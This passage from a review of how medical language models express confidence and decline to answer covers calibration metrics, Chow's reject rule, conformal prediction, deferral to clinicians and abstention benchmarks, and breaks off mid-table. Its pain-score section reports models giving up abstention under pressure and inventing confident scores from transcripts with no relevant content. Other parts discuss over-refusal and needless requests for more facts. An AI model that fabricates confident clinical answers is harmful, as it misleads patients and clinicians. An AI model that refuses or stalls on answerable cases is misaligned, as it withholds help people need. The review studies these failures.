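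The table may understate the effect of wording, because for each style the researchers reported the layer where the probe did best on the test questions. With other ways of choosing the layer, the fall ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, so changing the wording may do as much harm as moving to MMLU-medical. The models had only two to eight billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

She et al. tested more directly whether larger models' stated confidence remains reliable on harder questions. They compared MedQA with MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with ten options each.

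| Model | Accuracy, MedQA | AUROC, MedQA | Accuracy, MedXpertQA | AUROC, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.87 | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 45.0% | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.82 | 31.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.54 | 41.0% | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.46 | 30.5% | 0.49 |

On MedQA, three of the models gave confidence scores that helped separate right answers from wrong ones. These scores lost most of their usefulness on the specialist questions, where the models made far more mistakes. The scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 were of little use even on MedQA. The MedQA figures are imprecise, because a model that gets 96% of 200 questions right makes only eight errors from which to estimate an AUROC. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination, although the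 paper describes it as a measure of calibration.

She and colleagues also tested an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, with stated confidence, agreement and three measures based on token probability. None was useful on MedXpertQA. They then tried several ways to correct one of the signals, and the best raised its AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. The model answered only 15% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 10%, so there may have been little knowledge for any confidence signal to detect. The results for the newer models are more worrying because those models answered many of the questions correctly.

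Changing the language can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Bentegeac and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8b's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 on the US questions and 0.59 on questions from mainland China.

### Bins and hidden subgroups

ECE depends on how the analyst groups answers into confidence bins. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 100 cases and gets 85 right, then states 85% on another 100 and gets 95 right. With bins 10 percentage points wide, the two sets fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.10. With bins 20 points wide, they share a bin in which average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is 0, even though the model is right more often when it is less confident.

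The choice of bins used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE) can also change which model looks better. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* reports both ordinary ECE and a version with adaptive bins, which are set according to how the model's confidence scores are distributed. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was better calibrated than InternVL3-8B by ordinary ECE (0.132 against 0.158, where lower is better) but worse with adaptive bins (0.186 against 0.152).

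Adaptive bins help when most answers have similar confidence, as they often do with language models, because equal-width bins can then be nearly empty. Han and colleagues warn that their own ECE figures may be unstable for this reason. The Brier score needs no bins, but a change in it could come from accuracy, calibration or discrimination. Publishing the reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin would take almost no effort and would let readers judge for themselves.

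Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration for a group of patients, however the analyst draws the bins. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to its answer for each of 1,000 patients. It is right for 680 of the 800 patients with common conditions (85%) and 120 of the 200 with rare ones (60%). Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its answers for patients with rare conditions are much less reliable than its stated confidence suggests.

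The specialty results from Boie and colleagues suggest this is a real concern. Average ECE across the six models ranged from 0.041 for skin questions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. If some of the official answers in preventive medicine are debatable or depend on local policy, the models could lose marks for reasonable answers, which would also raise their ECE. The higher ECE therefore doesn't prove that the models are worse at judging their own knowledge of the subject.

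Testoni and Calixto found that the best model varied by specialty too. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (89% against 85%) but less well calibrated. A children's hospital would learn more from the paediatric results than from an average over all specialties.

Checking a model's confidence in every possible subgroup isn't feasible, because the groups soon become too small. If a model is right on 15 of 25 test cases from one group, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. A hospital could not tell from those cases whether a stated confidence of 80% was about right or far too high. With 200 cases and the same 60% accuracy, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%, which is enough to show that 80% is too high.

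## When a model should decline to answer

A clinic that gets a confidence figure with each answer still has to decide how low the figure can go before a person takes over. That threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on the drawbacks of declining to answer.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the standard solution in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore answer only when

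1 − p ≤ c, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − c

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as declining (c = 0.2), the model should answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

Choosing when a model should answer does not require an exact estimate of its chance of being right. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that with c = 0.2 the model should answer whether that chance is 88% or 96%. Miscalibration does harm here only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

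Overconfidence can make a model that follows Chow's rule do worse than one that declines every case. Take 1,000 cases in which a model states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c = 0.2 for declining, the model answers every case, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8. Its 300 errors give a total penalty of 300, whereas declining every case would have given 200. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. That would help with a model that is overconfident about pneumonia but not about heart failure. For the model in this example, recalibration would be enough, because it would lower the stated confidence to 70% and the rule would then decline.

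### When one mistake is worse than another

Sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is far worse than sending a healthy person to hospital. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a rule that accounts for such differences. The model calculates the average harm of each possible answer and chooses the least harmful one, but declines if even that answer would do more harm on average than declining.

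Suppose a chatbot advises people with chest pain. The penalty is 100 for missing a heart attack, 1 for an unneeded hospital visit, and 0.5 for passing the patient to a nurse for a phone call. The table gives the average penalty for each action for three patients.

| Chance of a heart attack | Stay at home | Go to hospital | Pass to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | **0.2** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 0.97 | **0.5** |
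| 70% | 70 | **0.3** | 0.5 |

The nurse is the best choice whenever the chance of a heart attack is between 0.5% and 50%. For the patient with a 3% chance, the chatbot can have 97% confidence that there is no heart attack, so a plain 80% confidence threshold would let it tell the patient to stay at home.

The result depends heavily on the penalties, which are invented here. If the nurse's call had the same penalty as an unneeded hospital visit, which is 1, the chatbot would never have a reason to decline, because going to hospital never has a penalty above 1.

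It is hard to agree on how bad an error is compared with a refusal. Franc and colleagues note that the two may not even share a unit, and few hospitals could say how many minutes of a nurse's time are worth one missed heart attack. A hospital can instead fix the highest error rate it will accept and let the model answer as many cases as that allows. Or it can fix the number of cases its staff can review and minimise the errors in the rest. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the model declines the cases with the highest expected harm. Both approaches still involve weighing errors against refusals. A clinic that requires 95% confidence, for example, implicitly treats a wrong answer as 20 times as bad as declining.

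### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among the cases a model answers, against coverage, the share of cases it answers. A hospital can use the curve to see what it gives up in accuracy or coverage by choosing one threshold over another.

Models C and D from the previous section were both right 80% of the time. Model C gave the same confidence for every case, so its curve is flat, with an error rate of 20% however many cases it answers. Model D's error rate is 5% if it answers only the 60% of cases with the highest confidence, about 14% if it answers 80% of them, and 20% if it answers them all.

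Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. A smaller area is better, but a hospital will operate at one point on the curve, and the model with the smaller area could be worse at that point.

A model can also have a low risk-coverage curve simply because it gets more questions right. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that this largely explained the apparent benefit of training language models to abstain. The trained models answered better but were not much better at choosing when to decline. Comparing each model's error rate at partial coverage with its own error rate at full coverage helps to separate better abstention from better answering.

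### Certifying a threshold from labelled cases

The simplest way to choose a confidence threshold is to collect answers already marked right or wrong and find the lowest threshold at which the error rate among answers at or above it is acceptable. This tends to give a threshold that is too low, because the error rate at the chosen threshold may have been acceptable in that sample only by chance.

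Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested a safer method on questions about medical images. It works as follows:

1. Mark a sample of the model's answers at the hospital as right or wrong.
2. For each of 100 candidate thresholds, count the answers above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true error rate above each threshold, with an allowance for having tried 100 of them.
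4. Use the lowest threshold whose limit is within the tolerated error rate. If there is none, the model answers nothing without review.

If 15 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 15%, but the 95% upper limit is about 22% even before the allowance, so the threshold fails at a tolerance of 20%. If 150 of 1,000 are wrong, the error rate is the same but the limit is about 17%. Strict tolerances require many marked answers. Under the researchers' rule, a threshold needs at least 168 marked answers above it to qualify at a tolerance of 5%, even if all of them are right.

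Across combinations of model, confidence measure and sample, certified thresholds exceeded a 20% error rate on new questions in 1 of 210 cases, with a rate of 20.3%. Thresholds from the simple search exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. Accepting every answer with at least 80% confidence, which needs no labels, exceeded it in 12 of 28 cases.

The researchers used five open general-purpose models. For SLAKE, one of the question sets, they used up to 1,000 labelled questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. The table shows the share of answers each model could give without review at a tolerance of 20%. The confidence measure is a hidden-state probe already trained on everyday photographs. The researchers could either use all the labels to set the threshold or use half of them to train a new probe on medical images.

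| Model | Accuracy | All labels on the threshold | Half on a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72% | 31% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 54% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 38% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 52% | 4% | 12% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 48% | 0% | 0% |

With fewer labels, training a new probe could reduce the share of questions a model was able to answer. With 500 labeled questions, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer 49% of questions with the ready-made probe and 5% with a new one, because too few labels remained after training to certify the threshold.

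An error rate of 20% is much too high for most clinical uses, and the researchers chose it only as an illustration. At 10%, the best model could answer 27% of the SLAKE questions. At 5%, no model could answer any questions. More accurate models should do better, but each needs its own certificate.

Treating related answers as independent makes a certificate look better than it is. When the researchers set one threshold for all five models and counted the five answers to each question separately, the ready-made probe could apparently cover 26.9% of SLAKE answers. Counting each question once reduced that to 6.0%, and the looser threshold from the first count failed to meet its guarantee on new questions. A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted ten scans of one patient as ten patients.

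The certificates also weight all errors equally. On SLAKE, the models were right on 79% of low-harm questions and 43% of high-harm ones. High-harm questions made up 15% of the set but only 5% of the answers the probe would accept at a 20% error rate, so the model would mostly relieve doctors of lower-stakes questions. On another question set, GMAI-MMBench, the models did better on the high-harm questions. No clinician checked the harm ratings, so both findings are tentative, but a hospital could easily make the same comparison with its own cases.

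### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a middle course between giving one answer and giving none. It returns a set of possible answers, and the set contains the right one at a rate that the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error rate, it works like this:

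1. Take 99 patients with known diagnoses whose records played no part in training the model.
2. Give each patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of patients and α is the error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so take the 90th score and call it q.
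4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose q is 0.85, so the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a breathless patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 10% of a blood clot in the lung and 5% of asthma, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives another patient a 92% probability of pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia.

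The list contains the right diagnosis 90% of the time if the new patient is like the other 99. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than q, so the correct diagnosis is on the list.

The argument assumes that the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is when they are drawn at random from one population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises that the argument assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one. A program that ignored the patient could meet it by listing every diagnosis for nine patients in ten and none for the tenth. The length of the lists therefore matters as much as the guarantee.

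The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 99 patients, the threshold could work for 84% or 95% of future patients, depending on the sample. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps the rate between 88% and 92%.

A system can use the length of its list of possible answers to decide when to abstain. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied the method to medical exam questions with a 10% error rate, using 30% of the questions for calibration. Accuracy was lower when the lists were longer, so a system could answer when the list has one entry and pass the case on otherwise.

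However, the 90% guarantee covers all the lists together, not the one-entry lists alone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis and 400 get several. The method allows 100 lists to miss the right diagnosis, and all 100 could be among the 600, making 17% of the single diagnoses wrong. A hospital that acts on single diagnoses should certify the error rate for those cases separately.

### Who the guarantee leaves out

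A 90% rate overall can hide a much lower rate for some patients. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for 45% of everybody else, the overall rate is still 90%:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee that its list will include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time for every possible kind of patient. A method can guarantee this for groups named in advance if it calibrates each group separately and each has enough patients. With a 10% error rate and fewer than nine calibration patients in a group, the position in step 3 is higher than the number of scores, so the method has to list every diagnosis.

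A hospital can also calibrate each diagnosis separately, so that the list includes a blood clot in the lung for at least 90% of the patients who have one. In the example above, the ordinary method left the clot off the list because its estimated probability was only 10%, although it was probably the most urgent possibility to rule out. Separate calibration could give clots a lower cut-off, which would make the lists longer.

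### What shift does to the guarantee

When the patients change, a new patient's score is no longer equally likely to fall in any position. If 25% of patients at a second hospital have scores above q, the lists there will miss the right diagnosis for those patients, and nothing in the output will show it. The certificates for thresholds have the same weakness. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a hospital must label new cases and certify again after a change of scanner, patients or style of question.

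Some shifts, such as covariate shift, are easier to correct because the hospital can weight the calibration cases to match its new patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model for MRI scans that is calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used on 5% infants and 95% adults. Each infant in the calibration set would get a weight of 0.1 and each adult 1.9. With these weights, 1,000 calibration cases would be only about as informative as 550 unweighted ones.

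Calibrating each diagnosis separately also protects against prevalence shift. If a disease becomes rarer but looks the same, the patients who have it still resemble the calibration patients who had it, so the guarantee for that disease holds.

When patients change gradually, a hospital can calibrate on recent cases only or give older ones less weight. Angelopoulos and Bates present a formula for how much of the guarantee could be lost, but it depends on how much the patients have changed, which nobody knows exactly. The hospital has to guess how quickly old cases go out of date, and it needs recent diagnoses to calibrate on.

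### Learning to defer

All of these methods are based only on the model's chance of being right, but passing a case on helps only if the person who receives it is likely to do better. The chest-pain example assumed a nurse who never makes mistakes. If the nurse misses one heart attack in ten, the nurse is the best choice only when the chance of a heart attack is between about 0.6% and 4.5%, instead of up to 50%. Above 4.5%, the chatbot should send the patient straight to hospital.

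In learning to defer, the system also estimates when the clinician is likely to be right. With equal harms, it passes on a case if

P(clinician is right) − k > P(model is right)

where k is the cost of the clinician's time, measured in the same units as an error. The table compares this with Chow's rule for three invented cases, using an 80% threshold for Chow's rule and k = 0.05.

| Case | Model right | Doctor right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
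|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual rash | 70% | 90% | Decline | Pass to doctor |
| Faint fracture | 70% | 60% | Decline | Model answers |
| Drug reaction | 85% | 97% | Model answers | Pass to doctor |

The gain comes from the fracture, where the doctor would have done worse than the model, and from the drug reaction, where Chow's rule would have let the model answer but the doctor was much better.

To learn these patterns, developers need past cases with the model's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer. Hospitals routinely record what the doctor decided but often have no independent check on whether it was correct. The estimates can also go out of date when staff change, which is a distribution shift in the doctors instead of the patients. A hospital without such data could at least measure how accurate its doctors are on the cases the model passes to them.

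### Guided deferral

A system can also be designed to help clinicians judge the cases it defers more accurately. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that reads reports of spinal MRI scans and estimates the probability of several kinds of narrowing in the lower spine. It handles the clear cases and defers those with probabilities closest to 50%. With each deferred case, it gives the clinician its estimate, the main reason for a finding of narrowing and the main reason against it.

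The researchers tested this with 20 people who had biomedical backgrounds but were not spine specialists. Each judged the 30 cases where the system was least certain of its prediction. Participants saw the system's guidance only when they disagreed with its prediction, and could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they were more accurate than the system alone. Whether they changed their answer depended on whether the system was right, so they were not simply deferring to it.

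The result is promising, but the design favoured the guidance. Participants saw it only when they disagreed with the system, so it could not reinforce a mistake they shared with it. No participants reconsidered their answers without guidance, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again, or from learning that the system disagreed. Specialists would also have less to gain. Strong and colleagues warn that clinicians may anchor on the system's suggestion. A hospital that defers a case to get an independent opinion may prefer to show the guidance only after the doctor has answered, as in the study.

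### The cost of declining

A model can also decline too often under Chow's rule. If the penalty is c = 0.2 for declining and 1 for an error, a model that is right 90% of the time should answer. Declining 1,000 such cases out of caution gives a total penalty of 200, whereas answering them would give 100 errors and a penalty of 100.

The downside of declining to answer also depends on what the model does instead. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models that could name a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. The models saw 50 synthetic cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence. They chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence was available, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

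Some of those requests may have been sensible, because nobody told the models that there was nothing left to reveal, and a careful doctor might also have wanted a test. But Qwen's questions did not reliably help when there was more to learn. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after an answer to its own question and 57% of the time after a randomly chosen fact, but Yang and Wu consider this difference inconclusive. Nor were its diagnoses reliably more accurate after its own questions. Giving it the option to ask, rather than only answer or abstain, prevented some wrong diagnoses but also lost some correct ones.

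Every question or referral takes time, and the harm from delay varies between patients. Waiting until morning for a doctor's opinion is usually fine for a rash but can be disastrous for a stroke. Chow's rule can handle this by letting c, the penalty for declining to answer, differ from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out. A higher c lowers the confidence that the model needs to answer. For a suspected stroke, however, it is usually better to send the patient to hospital without waiting to be sure of the diagnosis. A model may also have to decide repeatedly, as in *DoC* (2026), where it follows a conversation between a clinician and a patient and decides throughout whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait. Waiting does little harm while the clinician is still asking questions, and more once treatment could have begun.

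Declined cases also create work. A system that reads 1,000 scans a day with 80% coverage leaves 200 for doctors, which is nearly 17 hours of reading at five minutes each. If the hospital has only one doctor free, the scans will queue or the doctor will rush. A doctor who rushes may lose the accuracy that justified deferring to them, so the threshold for declining should depend on how many cases the staff can review properly.

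Refusals do the most harm to people who have nowhere else to go. Advice to see a doctor is close to useless for somebody who can't afford a visit. The same people may also get more refusals. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, language models did much worse in Somali and Hausa than in English, so a well-calibrated model with one confidence threshold for everybody would decline more often for Somali speakers. Lowering the threshold for them would replace refusals with wrong answers. Improving the model in Somali or providing a Somali-speaking nurse would be better, and a hospital can find out whether it needs to do so by reporting coverage separately for each language.

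Alarm fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to warnings because most are false, could get worse as models improve. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and marks 200 answers as uncertain. Even if it marks every error, 180 of the 200 marked answers are correct. A doctor who has approved nine correct answers in a row may well approve the tenth without reading it carefully. The hospital could mark fewer answers, but some errors would then carry no warning.

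## Whether medical language models decline when they should

A hospital can make any system decline by setting a confidence threshold below which the system doesn't answer. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no such threshold, so they depend on the model itself to decline when it can't answer. Researchers test whether models do this by removing something they need, such as a fact about the patient, the correct option in a multiple-choice question or the image a question refers to.

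### Removing a key fact

MedAbstain, a benchmark built by Machcha and colleagues, uses about 1,000 questions from MedQA and another 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini identified the fact in each question whose removal would make it hardest to answer, then rewrote the question without that fact. The researchers gave models both the original and the rewritten question, each with and without an added option to abstain.

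Uncertainty was measured with conformal prediction, as the average number of answers on a model's list. The table gives results for MedQA when the models answered directly, and the percentages show how often each model abstained.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Phi-4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts, no option to abstain | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| All facts, option to abstain | 4.6 (38%) | 3.4 (13%) | 2.5 (1%) | 2.0 (0%) |
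| Fact removed, no option to abstain | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Fact removed, option to abstain | 4.7 (49%) | 4.4 (21%) | 3.5 (3%) | 2.9 (0%) |

Adding the option to abstain generally lengthened the models' lists of answers more than removing the fact did, though for GPT-4.1 and Phi-4 removing the fact had the larger effect. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option does more for safe behaviour, but the comparison is biased in its favour. A list can hold five answers in the original questions and six when abstaining is one of them. GPT-4o-mini, when it reasoned step by step, listed every answer both times, so its average rose from 5 to 6 only because there was one more answer to list. The option was also bound to raise the abstention rate more, since a model can't abstain without it.

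A better comparison keeps the option to abstain and removes only the fact needed to answer. Abstention then rises from 13% to 21% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 1% to 3% for Phi-4, but both models still answer most of the questions.

The four GPT models never abstained in any condition, and some of GPT-4.1's results are identical to four decimal places whether the fact was included or missing. This is suspiciously uniform, and there may have been a mistake in how the results were recorded.

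Larger models were not reliably better. With the fact removed, abstention in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 9% in the smallest model to 49% in the 7B model, then fell to 21% in the 14B model. Qwen3-0.6B abstained on 41% of the complete questions and 39% of those with the fact removed, which suggests that its abstentions depended little on the facts given.

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention. Worked examples, including some where abstaining was correct, raised Qwen3-8B's abstention on the shortened questions from 13% to 29% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 49% to 22%. Turning on the Qwen models' "thinking" mode made them slightly less likely to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason more economically improved abstention.

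The instructions probably encouraged guessing, because they stated that only one option was correct and called for the models' "best effort", without mentioning that abstaining was acceptable.

The fact removed from each question was not always decisive. Human annotators reviewed 49 of the shortened questions and judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of them (78%) and could reasonably answer the other 11. GPT-4.1 still chose the original answer to 69% of the shortened MedQA questions, compared with 82% of the complete ones. It may have inferred the answer from the remaining facts, or remembered the question from its training data.

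A perfect model would therefore abstain on roughly 78% of the shortened questions rather than all of them, which is still far more than any model in the table did. The annotated sample covered only Qwen models, which abstained in 5 of the 38 cases where they should have and in 2 where they did not need to.

### Removing the right answer

CLEAR, the test by Guo and colleagues, changes the answer options but not the patient's details. The researchers gave 17 models questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the JAMA Clinical Challenges. One version listed the right answer with up to three or four wrong ones. The other versions replaced the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

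On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, a fourth option let GPT-5.2 avoid endorsing any of them. It chose the fourth option 51% of the time when that option was "None of the above", about 25% when it was "I don't know" and about 20% when it was "I need assistance". Choosing at random would give 25%.

Guo and colleagues compare how often a model chooses the right answer when it is listed with how often it rejects the wrong answers when it isn't. They call the gap between these rates the "humility deficit" and report that it is wider in larger models. The table gives their results for the JAMA cases, where a model rejects the listed answers by choosing "None of the above".

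| Model | Chose the right answer | Chose "None of the above" | Humility deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

The deficit is a poor measure of humility. Llama-3.2 1B has almost no deficit because it does no better than chance at either task. A model that learns more medicine will have a larger deficit unless its ability to reject wrong answers improves just as fast. The link between the deficit and model size is also weaker than Guo and colleagues suggest. It is clear in the Llama and Gemma families, but the deficit barely changes between the 4B and 32B versions of Qwen3, and it is smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. In their results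 for the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 had the highest abstention rate of all the models, although they write that it had the lowest.

GPT-5.2 was less likely to reject every option when it was given more wrong ones. It did so 84% of the time with one wrong option, 63% with two and 51% with three. Its accuracy when the right answer was present fell much less, from 90% to 79%. Some drop is expected, because each extra option gives the model another chance to find a wrong answer plausible.

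Guo and colleagues also offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, telling models to choose "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to make a diagnosis. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 1% of cases. They add that including this option can push models towards wrong answers. For GPT-5.2, wrong choices rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. Each set has 400 questions, so these changes amount to about 12 and 8 answers and could easily be chance. Several small models shifted by 10 to 30 points, but the direction depended on whether they reasoned step by step.

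CLEAR tests whether a model will reject a list of options that omits the correct diagnosis, which is different from recognising that a case lacks information. The case still includes all the facts, so a good doctor might know the diagnosis and see that it isn't listed. That doctor could truthfully answer "None of the above" but not "I don't know". This could explain some of the drop from 51% to 25%, but choosing a wrong diagnosis instead is still an error.

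Older models also did poorly when the label was more suitable. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models the option "insufficient information" when the correct answer was unavailable. Of the models tested, GPT-4o chose it most often, 38% of the time.

### Pain scores from sentences about canoes

It is usually hard to prove that a model could not have known an answer. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, found a case where this can be proved. They used recordings of 51 people who read sentences aloud with one hand in cold or warm water. The sentences were standard ones for speech research, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", in random order, so a transcript contains no information about how much pain the reader was in. A model that sees only the transcript should decline to rate the pain.

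The researchers checked this with a simple classifier that predicted pain. Its AUROC was 0.62 using the sound of the voice and 0.49, about the same as guessing, using the words. As a further check, they gave the language models transcripts in which the speaker stated a pain rating, and every model extracted the rating at least 94% of the time.

Seven models rated 163 of the uninformative transcripts and were given a clear way to abstain. Six of the models abstained at least 99% of the time. The researchers then told the models, in three wordings, that a doctor needed a number immediately and that refusing was not an option. The last column of the table shows how often the models gave a pain score with a stated confidence of at least 70%.

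| Model | Abstained when allowed | Abstained under pressure (range over wordings) | Confident score under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% (92–100%) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% (90–100%) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% (29–100%) | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% (14–92%) | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% (18–100%) | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% (29–45%) | 53% |
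| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% (0–45%) | 76% |

GPT-5.2 abstained 18% of the time with one prompt wording and 100% with another, so a test with a single wording could have made it look either very poor or perfect at abstaining. When it did give a score, its average stated confidence was 27%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B stated much higher confidence in the scores they invented. One model gave the fragment "10 inches" a pain score of 10 with complete confidence.

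De and Pavuluri treat a low-confidence score as a lesser fault than a confident one, which is fair when the instructions forbid refusal, but a low-confidence score could still do harm. In a comparison of forced answers for different patients, GPT-5.2 always gave a score of 1, the lowest on the scale. If the hospital's software stored the score and discarded the confidence, a patient in severe pain would appear comfortable.

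Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that failed under pressure, was also the only model that often invented scores when it was free to abstain. Its behaviour without pressure therefore did predict its failure, although the researchers say that such behaviour did not predict which models would fail.

These results are much better than those from MedAbstain and CLEAR, at least without pressure, but the task is also much easier. It is simpler to recognize that a sentence about a canoe contains no medical information than to notice that a case history lacks one blood result. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) is closer to the harder task. It includes 1,500 questions about facts that nobody mentioned in a patient's conversations with doctors. GPT-4o-mini correctly declined 90% of them when it saw only the latest visit and 70% when it saw the full history. The three other models tested also did worse with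 more text, perhaps because a long record contains more details that resemble an answer. Hospitals that give a model the patient's entire file should therefore test it on entire files.

### When the problem is the image

Medical models that read images often fail to abstain when the image is useless. Asadi and colleagues found this with missing images, and it can also happen when only the important part of the image is missing. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers covered the lesion in 200 skin photographs. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, abstained in only 12% of cases and usually diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the researchers asked it to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72% of cases. That is a large gain from a change of prompt, provided that the model still gives a diagnosis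 when the lesion is visible.

An abstention can also be unhelpful if it doesn't tell anyone what to do next. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* proposes that models should have three choices:

- answer, if the input is good and the model is likely to be right
- ask for clarification, if the image or the question is corrupted
- abstain, if the input is fine but the case is uncertain

A model with two reject options would send a blurred chest X-ray back to be retaken and refer a sharp but ambiguous one to a radiologist. A model with a single reject option would send both to the radiologist, who could do little with the blurred one.

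One study tested four medical models on chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the retina. It corrupted the images or questions, or paired an image with the wrong text. Accuracy fell sharply, and entropy was only weakly related to whether an answer was right. The study then trained a small network to estimate reliability from a model's hidden states, using fewer than 500 labelled examples. The network improved the AUROC by up to 6–8 percentage points over entropy-based measures. Like a linear probe, it works only where a hospital has access to those states.

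### Whether the results carry over to free text

A model that doesn't choose "I don't know" may still express doubt when it writes its own answer. Many free-text answers in the triage experiments came with conditions, which gives some reason to expect this. Tests of free text also tend to define abstention more broadly. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), for example, counts as abstention any stated uncertainty, clarifying question or remark that information is missing.

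*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested free text directly. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a good reply, the model would acknowledge the gap, qualify its advice or ask a question. The same four models judged the replies, and three doctors, including Afrasyab, rated a sample of 50 without knowing which model had written them.

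The table shows the share of replies that each rater considered appropriately cautious. The last column covers only clinical questions where Afrasyab thought the cut had removed something necessary.

| Rater | All 50 replies | 28 replies where a needed fact was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges, average | 76% | 79% |
| More lenient independent clinician | 70% | 68% |
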